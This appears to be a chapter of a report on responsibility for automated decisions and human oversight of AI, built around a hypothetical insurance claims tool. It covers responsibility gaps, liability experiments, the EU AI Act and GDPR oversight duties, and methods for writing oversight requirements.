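One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

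Newspapers mainly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but says they did so because they had wrong information. The plant's managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down, and they had told workers to cut corners when testing valves to save money. A presidential commission described these wider problems, yet still wrote early in its report that the equipment had been good enough "except for human failures".

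Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about its drivers' complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but no other party that had contributed to the death was convicted.

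The insurer could create a moral crumple zone just by printing the reviewer's name on every refusal letter. Customers, journalists and perhaps a court would then turn first to the reviewer, who had five minutes to review the file and no say in how the tool worked.

### Are the gaps just bad organisation?

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea contradicts itself. A gap is supposed to arise when blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. So either the harm was an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or somebody does deserve it and people haven't looked hard enough to find them.

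Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people often stop looking for who is responsible too soon because they overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but could have decided not to drive. With machines, someone else usually makes the earlier decision, such as a designer, manager or regulator, whom they call an "enabler". Apparent gaps in responsibility are often what they call control gaps, in which a system has less control over its behaviour than it needs to keep the risk acceptable. They attribute these gaps to faulty risk management and hold that enablers have a duty to close them.

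The argument from contradiction depends heavily on how one defines a gap. It concerns only blame, so it doesn't address the other three gaps. If nobody can explain a decision to a family, the family has a real complaint whether or not anyone deserves blame. The point about indirect blame is stronger. In the earlier storm example, no reviewer saw the payments that went wrong under the higher limit, but the manager who raised the limit could have foreseen the problem.

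*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a driver who knows they have epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment but had knowingly taken the risk. The chapter applies this to autonomous weapons and cars, and names the commander or the car's occupant as the most obvious person to hold responsible. The reasoning only covers people who chose to take the risk, so it does not always put the blame on the nearest person. At the insurer, it covers the manager who decided what the tool may do alone, but not a reviewer who must use the tool to keep their job.

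The other side has two good replies. The first, which the chapter itself concedes, is that there may be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The second is a response to the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare intelligent machines to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for software whose behaviour depends on its maker, its programmers and its users. If engineers decide this alone, they set the standard by which others will judge them.

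So the objection is right about many apparent gaps, but only where somebody has defined beforehand what each person should do. If the insurer requires a test on 500 old claims before each monthly update, whoever skips it is to blame for the refusals of claims that mention a cellar. Without that rule, the software company and the insurer can each reasonably say they expected the other to check.

### Measuring a person's influence

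Douer and Meyer propose a number for how much a person contributes to decisions made with software. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of zero. If Z is the final decision and Y stands for everything the automation took in, worked out and recommended, the measure is:

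responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the decision. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the automation's variables are known, which in this model can only come from the person. The measure is 0 if the automation fully determines the decision and 1 if the decision is independent of the automation.

Suppose the claims tool recommends paying half the claims and refusing the other half, and the reviewer overrides a random 3% of its recommendations.

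1. The final decisions also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit.
2. Once the recommendation is known, the decision matches it with a probability of 0.97. The remaining uncertainty is −0.97·log₂(0.97) − 0.03·log₂(0.03), or about 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 bits.
3. The measure is 0.19 / 1, or about 0.19.

The result is well above 3% because rare, unpredictable departures add a lot of uncertainty. Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, and the same calculation for that rate gives about 0.05.

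The measure captures influence and takes no account of whether the person used it well. The table shows this for six reviewers who all receive evenly split recommendations:

| What the reviewer does | Measure |
|---|---|
| Approves everything without reading it | 0 |
| Reads every file, and agrees each time because the tool is right | 0 |
| Changes 3% of recommendations at random | 0.19 |
| Changes exactly the 3% that are wrong, half of them payments and half refusals | 0.19 |
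| Reverses every recommendation | 0 |
| Ignores the tool and tosses a coin | 1 |

The best and worst reviewers can get the same score, and deciding by coin toss scores highest. The score also depends on the mix of claims. If the tool recommended payment for 90% of claims and the reviewer still changed 3% at random, the score would rise to 0.36, because there would be less total uncertainty to divide by.

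Douer and Meyer used the measure to analyse an imaginary weapon system in which a person and a program have different evidence about whether an object is a target. They assumed that the person knows how good the program is and combines the evidence perfectly. When the program was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share of responsibility fell below 20%, even though the person always made the final decision. When the two were equally good, the person's share was 60–80% if both were poor and 40–60% if both were accurate. The share rose when the person and the designers put very different values on the possible mistakes, because the person then had reason to rely less on the program.

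They conclude that a policy of keeping a person in the loop can be misleading, since the person may have a duty but hardly any effect on the decision. In their model, having a person in the loop can produce the same score as having one on the loop, partly because the model ignores time. For the insurer, the two arrangements differ as soon as a reviewer is away.

The insurer could use the measure as a warning sign. If reviewers formally decide all refusals but score 0.05 for months, somebody should measure their catch rate.

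### How people assign blame

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that following software's advice is often legally safer for a professional than rejecting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less liable than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

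Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists' liability in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. US adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682). The radiologist's conduct was always the same, and only the information about the AI changed. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

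| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Learning the AI's error rate made them more lenient, although in the cancer case this difference could have been due to chance. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, so these results don't predict verdicts.

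In some countries, court-appointed experts rather than jurors determine liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial across countries that tested whether the American pattern extends to these legal systems. It concludes that following AI advice can reduce liability. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

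If professionals face harsher punishment for wrongly disagreeing with software than for wrongly agreeing with it, disagreeing becomes a personal risk. Reviewers at the insurer rarely face lawsuits, but they face the same imbalance if a manager looks only at overrides that went wrong. The manager should look just as closely at wrong approvals, and should judge an override by what the reviewer could have known at the time, including how often the tool was wrong about that kind of claim.

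Software can also affect perceived responsibility by limiting what an overseer may do. *Don't blame me* (2026) tested a support system that blocked some interventions, focusing on cases where it was wrong to block them. The restriction didn't change how much responsibility participants gave the AI or its developer. So if an overseer feels less responsible because the software has removed an option, the developer won't necessarily seem more responsible. The paper recommends interfaces that show people how responsibility is divided and discourage them from treating the AI as a moral agent.

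### Does accountability make people check?

Holding people accountable can reduce automation bias, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task like the one in their 1999 experiment. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Holding participants accountable for other things, such as response speed, didn't have this benefit.

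Accountability imposed from outside may have less effect on professionals. In the 1998 experiment, telling airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people to begin with, so the result doesn't show that an employer can make pilots feel accountable.

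The insurer's target of 90 files a day makes reviewers accountable for speed. The experiments suggest that the insurer should instead ask them to explain a random sample of their decisions, both approvals and overrides. This will work only if reviewers have enough time to decide properly.

### Dividing duties in the claims tool

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend a condition they call tracing. For every important action of a system, at least one person involved in the system's design or use should understand what it can and can't do, and know that others may rightly hold them to account for that action. The insurer can apply this by asking, for each duty, whether the person responsible could have seen the problem and whether they could have changed the result. If either answer is no, the insurer must give them the missing information or power, or give the duty to someone else.

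| Role | Can see | Can change | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (the software company) | Training data, test results, fault reports from all its customers | The software and its instructions | Faults that reasonable testing would have found, and telling the insurer about known weaknesses and every update |
| Deployer (the insurer's directors) | The provider's test results, complaints, costs | Whether to use the tool, for which claims, and with how many staff | Choosing a suitable use, paying for enough review, and putting wrong decisions right |
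| Manager | Audit results, error rates by type of claim, workloads | Payment limits, review rules, targets, restarts | Payments that no reviewer sees, and the effects of the limits and targets |
| Reviewer | The file, the tool's evidence, the decision so far | The decision on that claim, and whether to halt the tool | Checking the claims they had the time and evidence to check, and reporting patterns |

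Responsibility for a wrong refusal depends on how it happened. If the tool showed the plumber's report and the reviewer had time to open it but didn't, the reviewer is responsible. If the tool left the report out of the evidence, the provider is probably at fault. But if the provider had warned that the tool often loses handwritten pages and the manager never told the reviewers, the manager is responsible. These are the organisation's own rules, and it can't use them to escape its legal duties.

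Reviewers need enough time to have real control over a decision. If reading a refusal file properly takes 12 minutes, a reviewer can do about 37 in a 7.5-hour day. A manager who assigns 90 a day can't fairly hold the reviewer responsible for reading the other 53 carefully. Reviewing all 450 daily claims at that pace would take 12 reviewers instead of five, and if costs rise in proportion, each review would cost $48 instead of $20. If the directors decide that this is too expensive, they have accepted some extra errors to save money and should answer for those errors themselves.

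The division also depends on people in each role sharing information with the others. A reviewer who notices three odd refusals about cellars can't tell whether they are part of a pattern, but the manager can if reviewers report them, and the provider can if the insurer passes the reports on. Each report needs a named recipient and a deadline for a reply. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* offers a method for finding such gaps in a specification before anyone builds the system.

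Some errors will surprise everyone, even after reasonable tests and careful review. Nobody deserves blame for those, but a family that has wrongly lost $6,000 needs the money just as much. The insurer should therefore correct the decision whether or not anyone was at fault. It can pay the family and explain what happened at once, then work out with the software company who should bear the cost. After that, the error is foreseeable, and somebody has to be responsible for preventing it.

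## What the law requires of human oversight

The insurer can divide duties among its staff as it likes, but the law may set a minimum level of human oversight. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers and deployers of certain systems to make human oversight possible, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that a machine makes alone. The UK, California and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each have a different test of whether a person is really involved.

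### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice.

Annex III covers insurance systems only if they assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. According to the law firm William Fry, the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used solely for claims management from this category. The claims tool is therefore probably not high-risk, though that could change if the insurer also used it to set health premiums. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) could also change and are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret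 the Act authoritatively.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk group by adding a human reviewer, because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions. But Bauer reports that, under the draft guidelines, placing a person between the system and the decision doesn't remove the system from the high-risk group if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

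The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The oversight duties do not apply until those dates, but companies already have to design the systems they will be selling in 2027.

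### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 mostly puts duties on the provider. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected results
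- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The fourth ability covers several acts. A reviewer disregards the claims tool's output by ignoring it and reading the file from scratch, overrides it by changing "refuse" to "pay" before the letter leaves, and reverses it by paying a family a month after refusing them. If the tool allowed only the first two, a family that had already been refused would have no remedy.

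A "safe state" depends on what the system does. For the claims tool, halting all letters and payments is safe for a day or two, but a family living in a hotel may run out of money if the halt lasts longer. The provider has to define the safe state, and the deployer needs a plan for the work that accumulates during a halt.

The article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how often they may accept wrong advice. Warnings have reduced over-reliance in some experiments, but physicians have followed wrong advice even after a course on using AI. A provider might try to satisfy the wording with a paragraph in the manual, but that would probably do little to help a reviewer with a backlog of sixty claims.

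Bauer reads the whole article as requiring a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. A regulator can easily check whether the deployer assigned and trained someone, but can't tell from these records whether that person would notice a wrong recommendation.

### Measures built in and measures left to the deployer

Under Article 14, a provider may use either or both of two kinds of oversight measure. It can build a measure into the system before selling it, where this is technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. In the claims tool, a button that holds a payment would be built in. The deployer would carry out a rule that a second person must read every refusal above $50,000, although the software could enforce it.

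This flexibility makes sense because a software company can't hire the insurer's reviewers. It also makes it easy for the company to pass a difficult problem on to the insurer. If the tool often misreads handwriting, the company could improve the tool, or write in the manual that staff must check every handwritten page. Adding the instruction costs the company nothing but may cost the insurer thousands of dollars a day. The article requires measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, which gives a regulator some grounds to object to such an instruction.

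VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from a German engineering association, says that the provider must treat oversight as a risk control and verify it like any other risk control. The provider's assessment of the oversight measures forms part of the system's technical documentation. A provider that relies on staff to read handwritten pages should therefore have some evidence that they can read them.

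### The two-person check

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera footage with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second person who trusts the first adds almost nothing. The rule doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, but hiding it is the safer design.

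EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the waiver could remove the check for some of the people who need it most. A shop that used face recognition to find banned customers would not qualify for the waiver, assuming other laws let it use the system.

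### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

The deployer's main duty is to choose the right people. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works
- suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that even correct use may create a serious risk
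- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace
- tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or assists in making them

The article doesn't mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Suppose the claims tool were high-risk and the insurer gave each reviewer five minutes for a file that takes 12 minutes to read. The insurer could cite this freedom, and a regulator could reply that a reviewer without enough time lacks "the necessary support". No court has decided the point, but the regulator seems to have the better argument, because the freedom is "without prejudice" to other legal obligations and exists so that deployers can carry out oversight.

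The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If a family appeals eight months after a refusal, the insurer could already have lawfully deleted the record of what its reviewer saw.

### The missing standard

Neither article sets numerical requirements, such as a minimum catch rate or a maximum time for a stop button to work. The EU leaves these details largely to harmonised standards, voluntary technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

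European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, and that the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The bodies published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the others were still in development.

The German standards institute, DIN, opened the draft on oversight, prEN 18229-3, to public comment until 7 October 2026. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is more concrete than the Act. It lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, on moving to a safe state, and on testing for automation bias. It also covers how fast people have to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where nobody can intervene in real time. For remote biometric identification, it includes mechanisms to keep reviewers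 independent. The draft divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review.

The final version may come quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible, decided that if the public comment stage has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and leave the remaining comments for the next edition. Providers would then have something to work from sooner, but it might be published with known weaknesses. The Commission also plans guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements. An international guide, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation, and comments on its draft closed in February 2026 (DIN, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025).

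### When a score is the decision

The GDPR already applies to the claims tool when the customer is a person rather than a company. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, the right applies only when a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a general prohibition, so an organisation has to comply even if nobody complains.

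Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

For years, it was unclear how the law applied when one organisation's software produced a score and another organisation's employee made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its clients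 made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court also reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender couldn't explain it without knowing the method.

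Not every score is a decision under this test. If a bank refused 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score would effectively be the decision. If it refused 40 and accepted the others after looking at their income and savings, the score would be one piece of evidence. The Court set no percentage, so the cases in between are uncertain.

The judgment concerned two separate organisations, but its reasoning could still count against the insurer. If reviewers approve every refusal without reading the file, the insurer would struggle to argue that a person made the decisions. And if the software company runs the tool as a service and sends the insurer verdicts, a court might treat the software company as the decision-maker. To defend itself, the insurer would need evidence that its reviewers check the files, which its approval rate can't provide.

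### Tests in the UK, California and US medicine

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Most such decisions are legal as long as the organisation informs people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so an insurer would have to treat injury claims differently from claims for burst pipes. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

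According to the UK regulator's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the Act, reviewers must weigh and interpret the software's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Routinely applying it isn't enough.

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The agency dropped insurance, which an earlier draft had included. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change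 the decision. If no one meets this test, the business must give notice, explain its use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is when people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision.

Under a 2016 law, decision-support software for clinicians is not a medical device, and so falls outside FDA regulation, if it meets four criteria. One excludes software that analyses medical images. Another requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA advises developers to describe the program's logic, data and limits in plain language, and to point out missing patient information. The agency considers clinicians who must act urgently unlikely to have time for such a review. In the same guidance, it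 relaxed an earlier position by allowing some programs to give a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

| Rule | What it examines | If the test is not met |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | How strongly the final decision depends on the automated result | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK law of 2025 | Whether a person's involvement is meaningful | The decision is usually lawful, with safeguards |
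| California's rules | What the person knows, analyses and may change | People get notice, explanations and often an opt-out |
| FDA guidance | Whether the software lets a clinician check its reasoning | The software is a medical device |

A reviewer who approved everything unread would fail the UK and California tests. The FDA's test mainly concerns the software's intended use and design, so a program could pass even if doctors never opened the evidence it offered. Intended use and design are easier to check before a product goes on sale, but they reveal less about how people make the decisions. California's test is the easiest of the four to turn into a job description, but it doesn't specify how much analysis is enough.

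### Do oversight rules legitimise bad software?

The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper on human oversight lists twelve assumptions that it considers wrong. EDPS sorts them into three groups:

- The technology: systems will operate only in the conditions their designers foresaw, and will hand unusual cases to people.
- People and software together: automation doesn't influence human judgment; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; operators have the authority to decide; people and machines work better together; operators have suitable ways to override; transparency and explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.
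- The people: operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

The experiments on over-reliance support much of this list, and the SCHUFA judgment undermines the idea that a decision counts as human whenever a person supervises it. The assumption about explanations needs a more careful reading, because the EDPS itself recommends explainable decisions as a technical measure. Its objection can only be to expecting explanations to work automatically. It also recommends audits, sampling, enough time for review, and feedback from the people affected.

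In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms. A government agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person overseeing it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve its use.

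A defender of the AI Act can reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. The deployer must also suspend a system that it has reason to think is dangerous, and public bodies must assess how most Annex III systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. People also sometimes correct software errors that would otherwise go through, as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did when their tool showed wrong scores.

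This reply answers part of Green's argument. The Act doesn't let a provider sell an inaccurate system just because somebody will watch it. But the rights assessment requires only a description of the oversight measures, not proof that they work, and providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. If the final standard keeps its clause on testing for automation bias, and the tests use realistic workloads, the standard would meet much of Green's demand for evidence. It still wouldn't give the public a say in whether a job centre should score unemployed people at all.

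### From legal duties to design properties

The table applies the duties to the claims tool, including some that would bind the insurer only if the tool were high-risk or used in another country. The duties are still a useful checklist for a tool they don't cover. Each property would need a number or a test before anyone could verify it.

| Legal duty | Property of the design |
|---|---|
| Understand limits and detect faults (AI Act, Article 14) | The screen names the kinds of claim that the tool often gets wrong, and managers see error rates for each kind |
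| Remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | The evidence against a verdict appears beside it, and the tool hides its verdict on a sample of claims |
| Interpret the output correctly (Article 14) | Every finding links to its page, and a score of 90% means that about 90% of such verdicts are right |
| Disregard, override or reverse (Article 14) | A reviewer can decide without the tool, change a verdict before it takes effect, and reopen a decision afterwards |
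| Stop in a safe state (Article 14) | One control holds all letters and money, and urgent claims pass to people |
| Two separate confirmations of a biometric match (Article 14) | The software blocks any action until two qualified people have answered, and neither sees the other's answer first |
| Competent overseers with authority and support (Article 26) | Only trained reviewers can approve refusals, overrides need no permission from a superior, and the daily quota allows time to read the file |
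| Monitor, report and suspend (Article 26) | Alarms reach a named manager, who can suspend the tool and has a direct contact at the software company |
| Keep logs (Article 26) | The tool stores what the reviewer saw and did for at least six months, and longer if customers can still appeal |
| Tell people about the system (Article 26) | Decision letters state that the insurer used an AI system |
| Human intervention and the right to contest (GDPR, Article 22, and UK law) | Each refusal letter offers a review by a person who can hear the customer and change the decision |
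| Meaningful involvement (UK law and California's rules) | The reviewer sees the whole file, can add information that the tool lacked, and can change the result |
| Independent review of the basis (FDA guidance) | The tool shows its reasons, its sources and any missing information, early enough for the user to check them |

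## Writing the requirements

The insurer and the software company now have to turn their decisions about automation, confirmation, override and responsibility into statements that a programmer can build and an auditor can check. They can do this in seven steps:

1. List the decisions that the tool makes or influences.
2. Set a profile for each decision: how far the tool acts alone at each stage, from acquiring information to carrying out the decision.
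3. Ask what could go wrong at each stage.
4. Assign authority: who may approve, change, stop and restart, and who answers for the result.
5. Write each requirement as a single sentence.
6. Attach a fit criterion, the measurable condition that shows whether the system meets the requirement.
7. State in advance what evidence would permit more automation and what evidence would compel less.

Designers often have to go back a step. If they can't find a fit criterion for a sentence, the sentence is probably too vague. If they have assigned a power that nobody has time to use, the profile is probably wrong.

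### Finding the decisions

The claims tool's obvious decision is whether to pay or refuse a claim. Designers can easily forget that it also decides which page to show the reviewer, whether a document is missing and which invoices look forged.

Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) offer 17 questions for finding decisions about how to divide control between people and AI in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*. They wrote the questions for DroneResponse, a system in which several drones search a river for a victim while firefighters supervise. The questions cover what people and drones need to know, when a person should step in, when a drone should explain itself, and when a person should raise or lower a drone's autonomy. One question is when and where the drones make decisions by themselves.

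Designers using the method collect answers from the people who will use the system through interviews, brainstorming and field studies. They use these answers to produce a diagram for each point where a person and the drones interact. The diagram shows the drone's role, the decision it makes, and the information and permissions it needs. It also shows how a person can intervene, which may mean supplying information, changing a permission or issuing a command.

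Suppose a drone is tracking a victim when its battery runs low. By default, it asks the other drones to choose a replacement and then flies home. The questions show that the drones need to know each other's locations, that a drone needs permission to serve as the replacement, and that firefighters want to be able to overrule the choice. Agrawal and colleagues then diagrammed the sequence of events for an override, in which the person assigns the tracking to a drone of their choice and, at the same time, suspends the first drone's search for a replacement.

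Designers could easily forget to suspend the search, and the drones might then also send their own replacement. Similarly, a reviewer who pays a claim by hand must also cancel the payment that the claims tool is holding, or the customer will be paid twice.

The drone project also shows that a safe default in one situation can be harmful in another. A drone with a low battery should normally fly home, but if it is the only one that has found a sailor in the water, it should land there and serve as a beacon.

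Agrawal and colleagues developed the method from five uses of drones and then tried it on a sixth, a building fire, using notes from earlier meetings with firefighters. They had not yet asked the questions in live sessions or built the interactions they had modelled. The questions make a sensible checklist, but nobody has shown that using them reveals more than an experienced analyst would find without them.

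### What the tool and the reviewer need from each other

*Coactive Design* (Johnson et al.) uses an interdependence table to work out what people and machines need from each other. Designers start with the subtasks, the abilities each requires, and the people and machines available. For each possible arrangement, they use colours to rate how well the performer can do the subtask alone and how much another person or machine could help.

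For the performer, green means fully able, yellow means not completely reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means none. For the helper, red means that no help is possible, orange that the help is essential, yellow that it would make the work more reliable, and green that it would make it more efficient. Part of the table for a water-damage claim might look like this:

| Subtask | Tool as performer | Reviewer as helper | What the tool must provide |
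|---|---|---|---|
| Check the policy's dates | Green: reliable | Red: nothing to add | Nothing extra |
| Read the plumber's handwriting | Yellow: sometimes wrong | Yellow: makes the reading more reliable | The page, a mark on doubtful words, and a way to correct them |
| Find out how long the pipe leaked | Orange: can compare documents but can't question anyone | Orange: has to phone the plumber | A request for help before it recommends anything, and a place to enter the answer |

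The method produces the last column, which Johnson et al. derive by asking what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct. To help with the handwriting, the reviewer must be able to see the page, count on the tool to mark every word it reads with low confidence, and change the tool's readings.

Johnson et al. used the method in a virtual competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams operated a simulated humanoid robot. Their team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The win is weak evidence for the method, since the teams differed in many other ways.

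Their account of one task, attaching a hose, is more useful to a designer. The operator gave 99% of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% came from a control the team had kept for moving single joints, and without it they would have failed three of the five runs. An insurer that removed controls because reviewers seldom used them might lose the ones it most needs in an emergency.

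Engineers still use the method. The 2026 thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* bases its supervision screens on it.

### Asking what could go wrong

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards before they cause harm. It treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands to a process, receives feedback, and acts on its model of the process. At the insurer, the reviewer controls the tool, and the tool controls the payments.

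The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a four-step analysis. Its inputs are the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and an account of who controls what. It produces requirements and scenarios that explain how the system might violate those requirements.

1. Name the losses, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. The insurer's hazards include leaving a valid claim unpaid and paying an invalid one.
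2. Draw the control loops, with the commands going down and the feedback coming up.
3. For each command, look for four kinds of danger: not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and ending it too soon or too late.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) turns the results of the third step into requirements by stating when a controller shall or shall not give a command. The table shows this for a reviewer's command to hold a payment.

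| Danger | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The reviewer doesn't hold a payment when another customer has used the same invoice | The reviewer shall hold a payment when its invoice appears in another customer's claim |
| Given | The reviewer holds a payment when the file is complete and undisputed | The reviewer shall not hold a payment without naming the missing or doubtful fact |
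| Wrong time | The reviewer holds the payment after the money has left | The reviewer shall place a hold before the payment deadline |
| Wrong duration | The hold runs out before the plumber's report arrives | The tool shall keep a hold in force until a reviewer lifts it |

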